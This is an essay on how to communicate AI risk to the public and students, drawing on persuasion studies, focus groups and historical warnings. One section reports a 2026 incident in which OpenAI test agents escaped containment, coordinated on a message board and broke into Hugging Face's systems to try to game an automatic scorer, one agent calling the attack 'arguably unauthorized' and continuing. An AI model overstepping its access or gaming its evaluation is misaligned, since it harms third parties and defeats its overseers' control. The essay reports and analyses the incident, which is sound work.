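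Exponential growth bias probably explains less about responses to AI warnings than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. As they argue, it could make the progress in a detailed forecast such as *AI 2027* seem too fast to be true. But people don't need to extrapolate a curve to understand a one-sentence message that AI could cause extinction, so the bias can't easily explain why such messages did badly. Some people also expect AI progress to slow down, and they can believe this, rightly or wrongly, while understanding exponential growth.

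### Does the danger lack a personal reference?

The last reason Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people cannot relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. They call this the self-reference effect, originally a finding about memory. Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed in 1977 that people remember a word such as "shy" better after deciding whether it describes them than after deciding what it means. Many later studies confirmed this. A personal connection may therefore help people remember a warning, but the memory experiments don't show that it would persuade them or make them act.

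The idea is more plausible than its original evidence suggests, because it fits what researchers know about distance. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) starts from a similar premise, based on earlier research suggesting that people judge a concrete situation differently from an abstract label. Its survey therefore covers both 12 named AI risks and 10 realistic uses of AI described without naming the risks. The best test of whether personal relevance changes political views comes from two experiments on other topics.

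### Writing a distant risk into one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write a story about how a future event would affect their own lives. Participants answered questions about themselves, and the system used their answers to write an opening, such as one set on a day when a cyberattack has disabled satellites. Participants then spent six or seven minutes continuing the story. When they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

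One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about satellite security. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other used the same system to write about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The figures below are standardised differences.

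| Effect of writing the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. The stories raised support among people who knew little about science funding (by 0.32 compared with the expert story) but had almost no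 effect on the rest.

The two experiments also measured policy views differently, which makes them harder to compare. For satellites, people answered seven questions about how important security was, how much to spend on it and how they would vote. For science funding, they answered only two, including one about how much American science had benefited them personally. Someone who has just imagined waiting 14 months for a doctor might not feel that science has done much for them, whatever they think about its budget.

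Closeness seems to explain only part of the change in views about satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 0.24 of the 0.54 difference from the expert story, assuming that closeness affects policy views and not the reverse. The rest may have come from learning something new, since many participants said they had not realised that card payments and navigation depend on satellites.

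Some people became so absorbed in their own situation that they lost sight of the policy. About 13% of the complaints about the science-funding stories were of this kind, and in the other experiment some participants said the story never explained how better security would have helped. Others did not believe what they were writing about. One called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Vivid details can help some readers picture the danger but make others doubt it.

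Neither experiment concerned AI risk, and both measured people's views immediately after the task. They still suggest that a personalised story would have the most effect on people with few settled opinions. A hospital worker, for example, might write about a shift when an AI agent has locked staff out of the computers. The worker would find that easier to believe than extinction, but would still need to hear why such a lockout makes extinction more likely.

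Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also be abused. It could make an invented danger feel as close as a real one, so anyone using it should tell participants beforehand what the story is about and how strong the evidence is.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a real incident gave communicators something to describe. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests had fewer safeguards than its public products, but OpenAI still meant to keep the AI agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private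 data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents with the attack the next day. It could have noticed earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, and on 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff repaired the service and resumed the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

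Two researchers from METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They were wrong about the scorer, and OpenAI says the break-in did not improve their results.

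Early accounts made the incident sound milder. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune added that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating. OpenAI's later report supports Carreira's point, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not to cause damage. It gives less support to Fortune's, because one agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal of solving the task.

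The independent investigation was also limited. It covered little outside one week in July, and the agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its plans to fix them. Greenblatt says the investigators took no payment from OpenAI and did not check OpenAI's own report.

A speaker could describe the incident fairly in a few sentences: "OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking problems and meant to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of them got out, worked together and broke into another company's computers, apparently to cheat on the test. Nobody told them to do it." Calling the incident an attempted AI takeover or an ordinary software fault would be false.

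### How focus groups reacted

In Engagious's focus groups in July and August, warnings from company heads failed to persuade conservatives, but a later account of this incident made catastrophic risks plausible to participants. Engagious had not planned to test this. It had expected people to be willing to believe in larger dangers after hearing about risks to jobs and children, but found that they also needed a real example.

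One explanation is that a warning from a company head only works on people who trust him, while an account of an event only requires them to believe that it happened. Participants also compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. They had already seen in fiction what an out-of-control machine might look like, and the incident suggested that one could exist.

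Other changes to the August script may explain part of the difference. Engagious acknowledged in it that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have prompted the talk of films. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new argument scored much better, so participants may have been more sympathetic before they heard about Hugging Face. The groups were also too small to represent the public.

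People who held the new belief still wanted different things. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

The last of these groups met on 20 August, six days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Engagious's summary lists deception as part of the example, but Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer. Campaigners who use the incident now should make that distinction, even if the earlier version is more frightening.

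### Nuclear war, the ozone layer and the year 2000

Communicators have warned about unseen dangers before. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew around 100 million American viewers on 20 November 1983. It showed ordinary people in a real town, which made the danger feel closer, much as a personalised story does. The size of the audience is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid anything that reminds them of death.

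Findings about the film's influence conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak as evidence that the film made nuclear war more salient and mobilised the public. William Adams and colleagues, who polled Americans before and after the broadcast, found surprisingly little change in their opinions on nuclear policy. Both findings could be right, because people can think more about a danger without changing their minds about what to do. Many people had also already made up their minds. About a million protested against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, well before the film.

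The film's effect on President Reagan may have mattered more than its average effect on viewers. He saw it before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. However, he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and nobody can say how much the film contributed.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film worked because nuclear war was not really remote. Audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of older people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this view, an AI catastrophe is much harder to convey because nobody has lived through anything like it.

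The warning about the ozone layer is a partial counterexample. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had seen this happen, yet in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used the gases. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases worldwide.

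The ozone layer is invisible, but people had seen satellite pictures of a "hole" in it and already knew about sunburn and skin cancer. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the image of a broken shield made the problem easy to understand. People may understand a danger without precedent if they can connect it with a harm they know. The remedy was also fairly easy, because only a few companies made the gases that damaged the ozone layer and substitutes were on the way. Companies that want to build more powerful AI have no comparable substitute.

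The Y2K problem was even easier to demonstrate. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Programmers could set a clock forward and watch a system fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when the date came. A US Senate committee called its final report *Crisis Averted*, but many people concluded that Y2K had been a false alarm.

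The Y2K repairs probably prevented serious failures, although the same result might have cost much less. A few uncorrected faults caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The sceptics still had a case, because countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems, as the economist John Quiggin pointed out. But some of them ran fewer old systems, and others used commercial software that suppliers had already repaired for everybody.

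### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

Y2K shows why it is hard to get credit for preventing a disaster. The result usually looks the same whether the danger was real or not.

| | Precaution taken | No precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | Nothing happens | Disaster |
| The danger is not real | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Many people call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the term for a different problem, which is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

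Even a justified warning will often turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose a disaster costing £100 million has a 5% chance of happening, and a precaution costing £1 million would prevent it. The expected saving is:

0.05 × £100 million = £5 million

The precaution is clearly worth buying. But 19 times out of 20 the disaster would not have happened even without it, so whoever recommended the spending may look foolish.

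Repeated false alarms can make people ignore a real one. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary hurricane warning in 1996 had little influence on the decisions of South Carolina residents who had received it when another hurricane approached later that summer.

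At least one warning about AI appears to have been a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in case people used it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and may have been sensible given what OpenAI knew, but critics still cite it when companies call their products dangerous.

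Stating the uncertainty can help protect credibility. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, from a series of forecasts, whether to treat a town's roads against ice. More false alarms reduced people's trust, but having slightly fewer did not increase it much. Telling people the probability of freezing helped them make better decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. A warning that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is not proved wrong if no catastrophe happens, unlike a warning that AI will cause one.

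Campaigners can also say in advance what evidence would show that a precaution worked. Scientists kept measuring the ozone layer and modelled what would have happened without the treaty. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. A public record of the dangerous faults that testers found and companies then corrected would provide similar evidence for AI safety tests.

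### Have the incidents of 2026 made the danger visible?

Specialists now have many cases to study. The Decoder describes a METR report that documents 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and says it delayed the training of some of its most advanced models in response.

Public opinion has changed much less. In a poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The share was about the same in August 2025, before any of these incidents. This kind of question doesn't measure how certain people are, so the incidents may have made some people who already agreed more certain without changing the total.

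Feelings may have shifted more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. But people had many other reasons to get angry over those two years, including jobs and data centres.

The Hugging Face incident lacks most of what made the ozone hole memorable. There is no picture of it, nobody was hurt, and the victim is a company most people have never heard of. The incident also takes some effort to understand, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most of Engagious's participants first heard of it in their focus group, weeks after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it.

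An incident can also reassure people. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people often feel safer after hearing about a near miss because nothing terrible happened, unless the account stresses how close the disaster came. Some people may conclude from the Hugging Face incident that companies catch runaway agents in time. Others may assume, as Kates's flood-plain residents did about floods, that the worst AI incident so far is about as bad as such incidents get.

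### Is a small incident fair evidence of a much larger danger?

The break-in is direct evidence that training and controls can fail to keep agents within the limits their developers set. It also shows that agents can cooperate without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could defeat people determined to stop it. These agents got in one another's way, crashed a service and made little effort to hide from humans, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening.

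The agents were also working on hacking problems, many of which may have been impossible; 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent asked to book a flight would have less reason to break into anything. But the tests took place at one of the world's leading AI companies, which had meant to contain its agents and had several chances to notice that it was failing.

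A simple calculation shows how far such an incident should move someone. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that companies will fail to control much more capable agents. If they are going to fail, she would have expected an incident like this by now with a probability of 60%. If they are going to succeed, she would have expected one with a probability of only 20%. The incident is three times as likely in the first case, so her estimate should rise to:

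(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

A catastrophe would also require other things. If she puts their combined chance at 10%, and the incident is no evidence about them, her estimate of a catastrophe rises from 5% to 7.5%. That is a substantial increase, but most of her doubts remain.

Someone who thinks early failures are normal even in technologies that become safe might put the two probabilities at 60% and 50%. Their estimate of a catastrophe would then rise only from 5% to about 5.5%. Much of the disagreement about the Hugging Face incident is about these probabilities, and people can agree on all the facts while disagreeing about how surprising it was.

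By the same reasoning, with the woman's original numbers, a period without any such incident should have lowered her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to about 3.3%. Campaigners who present each new incident as evidence of danger should therefore be willing to count years without incidents as evidence against it, though this evidence is weaker if companies have started to hide their failures.

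## Keeping students and the public engaged after the first message

News of an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face may alarm people for a day, but a campaign or a course needs them to care months later. Few experiments on AI messages have checked whether people still care by then, so the best evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from political scientists, who more often follow up with their participants.

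### How quickly persuasion fades

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, combined 18 experiments, mostly on American politics. Participants read or watched something, answered questions straight away and answered them again about ten days later. He measured how much of each effect was left:

persistence = effect in the second survey ÷ effect in the first survey

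The average was 44%. Suppose a talk on AI raises students' concern by 8 points out of 100, compared with students who heard a different talk. If the effect halves every ten days, 4 points remain after 10 days, 2 after 20 and 1 after 30. After 90 days, hardly anything remains:

8 × (½)⁹ ≈ 0.02 points

Real effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In one of the 18 experiments, people who had read newspaper opinion pieces answered the questions a third time. 52% of the original effect remained after 10 days and 50% after 30 days. By those figures, the talk's effect would still be about 4 points after a month.

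Longer studies found further losses. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, questioned 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after similar conversations. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

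Coppock sorted the experiments by how long he expected their effects to last. Those he expected to fade mostly drew attention to something people already knew, and they kept 18% of their effect after ten days. Those that gave people new information kept 58%. In the weighted-sum model of opinion, new information adds a consideration, while a frame only changes the weights on existing ones, and those weights can drift back.

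A causal explanation could therefore have a larger lasting effect than a slogan that raises concern more at first. If a slogan raises concern by 6 points and 18% of that increase remains ten days later, concern is still up by about 1.1 points. If an explanation raises concern by only 3 points but 58% of the increase remains, concern is still up by about 1.7 points.

Coppock admits that other researchers might sort the experiments differently and that he would now move a few himself. Still, when people learned what most economists thought about a policy, only 15% of the effect on their views remained after ten days, which should worry campaigners who rely on surveys of AI researchers.

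Repeating a message helps for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. A week later, 83% of the effect of three messages remained, compared with 32% of the effect of one. But three messages did not persuade more people than one, and after eight weeks the difference had gone, with 6% to 8% of people still persuaded either way. Fear may be easier to renew. In *Fanning the flames or burning out*, people who read a different threatening climate story on each of three days were as afraid on the last day as on the first. But frightening people every day is not a practical way to keep them engaged for a year, and it risks message fatigue.

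The result of an action can last after the motivation for it has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI about the charity gave 21p more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had kept the original donations. A speaker who has just interested a room of students should therefore ask them to sign up that evening for something such as a reading group that meets the following week.

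### From passing interest to lasting interest

The students also need a reason to return to that reading group. *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) describes how a passing interest can become a lasting one. The examples below apply its phases to a student who hears about AI risk.

| Phase | What the student does | What could help her move on |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered situational interest | She watches a video about the Hugging Face break-in because it is surprising. | A question the video leaves open, and somewhere to take it |
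| Maintained situational interest | She comes to a weekly discussion because her friends go and the tasks are good. | Tasks she can do well, and enough knowledge to ask her own questions |
| Emerging individual interest | She looks up how researchers test AI agents without anyone telling her to. | Harder problems, and someone who can help when she is stuck |
| Well-developed individual interest | She keeps working on a project after her first three attempts fail. | Colleagues, new problems and possibly a job |

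In the first two phases, her interest depends on the situation, so if the discussion group closes, she may never think about AI risk again. In the last two, she has begun to stay interested outside the group. People don't automatically move from one phase to the next, and interest can fade in any of them.

OISE's *Exploring interest in education* describes interest in a subject, knowledge of it and the value people place on it as growing together. Someone who knows almost nothing about AI can be startled by it but cannot yet be curious about a particular problem. A teacher who repeats the startling message each week keeps students in this first phase of interest.

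Competence matters because people seldom stay with something they always fail at. A first-year student can't work out how to control advanced AI, but she can read the instructions a company gives its chatbot, try to get the chatbot to break one and write up what happened. She will have learned first-hand something that most people who argue about AI have never checked.

The company of others gives a student a reason to come back when the subject alone would not. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (2026), a later article on the same model, lists other people among the influences on whether interest starts, along with genetics, personal characteristics and the design of the surroundings. The same talk can therefore interest one student and bore another.

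She also needs something to do. In the tetanus study, a map and a time to go helped people who intended to get the injection follow through, but that took only one visit. Keeping people interested requires tasks that lead to further tasks, such as summarising a proposed law, comparing it with another country's, and then sending comments to the committee considering it.

The model describes these changes better than it predicts them. It does not include an estimate of whether a phase takes weeks or years, or a way for a teacher to tell that a student has reached the next one. Interest also does not always lead to agreement. A student may become fascinated by AI risk and conclude that people exaggerate it, or become fascinated by AI and go to work for a company building it.

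### What students already worry about

Many students are worried about AI before anyone warns them, but mostly about work. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, 60% of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. The second figure can also include worries about other things, such as rent or war.

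King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 university students in Great Britain the following April. Among the students, 68% were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, and 60% expected AI to have made the job market much tougher by the time they graduated. Thirty-four percent thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public.

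The same students were more hopeful than the public in other ways. Of the students, 43% thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, and 56% were excited about the new jobs it might create. Men were more positive than women (52% compared with 39%). A speaker who assumes that a student audience is all frightened or all enthusiastic will misjudge about half of it.

American surveys show a similar pattern. Scripps News reports a survey in which 69% of 2,000 students worried about finding a job because of AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 73% of adults under 30, many of whom are not students, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Gallup found that excitement about AI among Generation Z had fallen by 14 points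 in a year to 22%, while anger had risen by 9 points to 31%. Excitement fell even more among those who used AI every day, so unfamiliarity does not explain the change.

Fewer students have acted on their worry. Rea (2026), in *AI career anxiety is rising faster than job losses*, reports that 13% of British students and people early in their careers had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% the year before, and about another third were considering it. In the King's College London survey, 60% of students thought universities could prepare them for AI, but only 36% thought they were getting that preparation. Another alarming talk about jobs would mostly repeat what these students already believe. Practical career help might bring them to events where they can also hear about larger risks.

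### Warnings about examinations

*Warning Students of the Consequences of Examination Failure* (2023), published in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, followed 1,530 pupils aged 14 to 16 over their last two years of secondary school. Pupils who paid attention to teachers' warnings about failing examinations and took them as a challenge were later more engaged in mathematics, and more engaged pupils got better results. Earlier studies had linked taking such warnings as a threat to lower engagement and worse results.

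A pupil who knows how to revise hears "If you fail, you won't get into college" as a problem to work on, but one who has revised hard and failed before hears it as a prediction of what will happen to them.

The researchers controlled for pupils' earlier engagement and results, which makes it less likely that keen pupils both felt more challenged and worked harder. Other differences between pupils could still explain the link, because pupils weren't randomly assigned to feel challenged. The researchers recommend using such warnings cautiously, because teachers find it hard to judge how a pupil is taking one. They also suggest building pupils' confidence with feedback on how they are working.

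A warning about AI is hard to take as a challenge, because no pupil can make AI safe on her own. A teacher can still set a task within a pupil's reach, such as explaining to the class one disputed step in the argument behind the warning. It would also help to have pupils anonymously answer a question at the end of the lesson, such as "Did today leave you with something you could do, or only something to worry about?"

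### Anxiety and action in climate education

Climate change raises the same difficulty, and teachers have dealt with it for longer. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

Acting on a worry does not always relieve it. Maria Ojala found that Swedish 12-year-olds who coped by thinking about what they themselves could do were more engaged with the environment but also felt worse. One possible reason is that a child who takes on a global problem alone has a lot to feel responsible for. Children who found reasons for hope, such as trust in scientists and other people working on the problem, were also more engaged and tended to feel better.

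Taking part in collective action may protect some people from the depression that can accompany anxiety about a risk. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues studied 284 American students and found that climate anxiety was associated with symptoms of depression mainly among those who took little part in collective action. Individual action, such as recycling, did not affect this association. The study surveyed students only once, so it cannot show that collective action protected them. Depression may instead have kept some students from taking part.

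One experiment shows that a single talk can have a lasting effect on what students do. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Bustamante randomly assigned undergraduates at an American college to hear either a 50-minute talk on how eating meat contributes to global warming, which also covered the health benefits of eating less, or an unrelated talk. According to dining hall purchase records, students who heard the talk on meat bought about 9% fewer meat meals over three years than they otherwise would have, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

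This seems to contradict the studies of decay, but the students faced the same choice in the canteen queue several times a week, could act on it alone in a few seconds and may soon have formed a habit. AI risk gives students no choice as frequent or as easy to act on. A weekly meeting is probably the closest substitute a teacher can arrange.

### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a longer introduction to AI risk than most experiments do. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard questioned him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin also raised objections, for instance that language models learn from human writing and may understand human values better as a result. Soares and Kestin wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares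 helped measure the effect of his own talk.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose a range, and the study reports the midpoint of the median range, which moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". A median can move a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

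The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Their mean estimate rose by 12 points, and their confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Some of that confidence may be an illusion of understanding, since it came after only an hour.

The audience was unusual even for Harvard. Before the talk, nearly all of them already considered the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in a 2024 survey. Two years of news may explain part of that gap, but most of the university clearly did not share the audience's view. Only four of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates.

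People also dropped out of the study within the hour. About 180 attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those gave no answers that could be matched afterwards. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who answered the first survey was:

(89 × 6.4 + 40 × 0) ÷ 129 ≈ 4.4 points

The second survey came straight after the event, and nobody questioned the audience again. If the effect faded as much as Coppock's average, a rise of 6.4 points would have shrunk to 2.8 within ten days. Some attendees may also have bought the book, read it and become more worried.

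Organisers of a popular talk could measure its effect cheaply. If more people register than the hall can hold, they can draw lots for the seats and survey both groups three months later. Comparing the groups would show the talk's effect on people who wanted to attend, but would reveal little about its effect on people with no interest in the subject.

### Who finishes, who returns and who stays

Courses and student groups meet the same people repeatedly, unlike a single talk. Most figures on how well they keep people come from the organisations that run them, and a course's completion rate can vary widely depending on who is counted. Suppose 400 people get a place on an AI safety course, 300 come to the first meeting and 225 finish. The completion rate is 75% of those who started or 56% of those who got a place, so a reader needs to know which figure the provider is using.

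Commitment strongly affects completion rates in free online courses. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente analysed courses that Harvard and MIT offered on the platform edX. In 2017–18, about 3% of all participants finished, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Paying may have encouraged some people to continue, but people who meant to finish were also more likely to pay. For the same reason, AI safety courses that select applicants are likely to have high completion rates whatever the quality of the teaching.

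Later work is a better sign of lasting interest than a certificate. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety, surveyed people from its first four programmes in 2024, and 78% of those who replied were working on AI alignment or control. Only 46% had replied, however. If none of the others worked in the field, the true share would be:

0.78 × 0.46 ≈ 36%

The real figure is probably between the two. Many of these people were committed to the field before MATS chose them, so even a perfect survey of alumni could not show how many would have entered it anyway. Comparing applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one would give a much better estimate.

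Evidence on university groups often comes only from people who stayed involved. In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded many such groups, asked about 200 people what had led them to work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and many credited a student group. This shows that groups matter to some of the people who stay, but not how many students came twice and never thought about the subject again. A group could learn more by listing everyone who attended in October and counting how many were still attending in March.

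Views are an even weaker measure. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared makers of AI safety videos by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusted for their own judgements of the audience and the message. Minutes are more informative than views because someone who leaves after 40 seconds counts for less than someone who watches to the end. But total minutes don't show whether people come back. A million people who watch one video for ten minutes produce the same total as a hundred thousand who watch ten videos for ten minutes each. Video makers can see in their own statistics how many viewers return, and publishing that number would help everyone else.

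### A trial for students

An experiment could test how different introductions to AI risk affect what students do three months later. It would randomly assign students at several universities to watch one of four 15-minute talks online.

| Group | Talk |
|---|---|
| Fear | What an AI catastrophe would mean for people like them, and that many researchers take it seriously |
| Fear with a remedy | A shorter version of the same, followed by one proposed safeguard, how it would work and how students could help to bring it about |
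| Causal explanation | The steps by which people could lose control of AI, in calm language, with the evidence for each step and an objection to it |
| Comparison | The history of computing |

Each of the first three groups would need at least three versions of its talk, written by different people, because otherwise one good joke or clumsy sentence could decide the result.

At the end, all the students would get the same invitation to a weekly discussion of AI at a named time and place. If only the remedy group heard about it, that group would naturally attend more. Three months later, everyone would get an invitation to a one-hour debate on whether people could lose control of AI. The main result would be the share of each group that came to the debate. Sceptics have as much reason to attend a debate as believers do, so attendance would measure interest and not agreement. The organisers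 could take it from the door list, without a questionnaire.

The researchers would also survey the students straight after the talk, ten days later and after three months. They would ask how likely and how severe a catastrophe seemed, whether students thought they could help to prevent one, and whether the talk had felt like a challenge or a threat. Students would also write down how the harm might happen, step by step, because this shows what they remember better than asking whether they understand. The researchers would ask about anxiety and sleep to find out whether a talk kept students interested but caused too much distress.

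If 10% of the comparison group came to the debate, the researchers would need about 700 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. They would need a similar number to detect an effect on concern that began at 0.3 standard deviations and halved. If a third of the students didn't answer the last survey, the researchers would have to start with about 1,050 in each group, or 4,200 across the four groups. Detecting an effect on concern that faded as much as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found would take thousands more students in each group, which is another reason to rely on attendance.

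The explanation talk differs from the fear talk in tone as well as content, and it offers no remedy. If it worked better, it would be unclear whether the steps in the explanation or the calm tone made the difference. A fifth group that heard the explanation followed by the same remedy would at least show whether the two work better together, but it would require another thousand students.

Before students agree to take part, they should know that the talk may describe a global catastrophe. They should be able to stop watching without losing marks or payment, and their teachers should not learn who stopped. At the end, the researchers should send everyone the explanation, including its objections, so that nobody hears only the frightening version.
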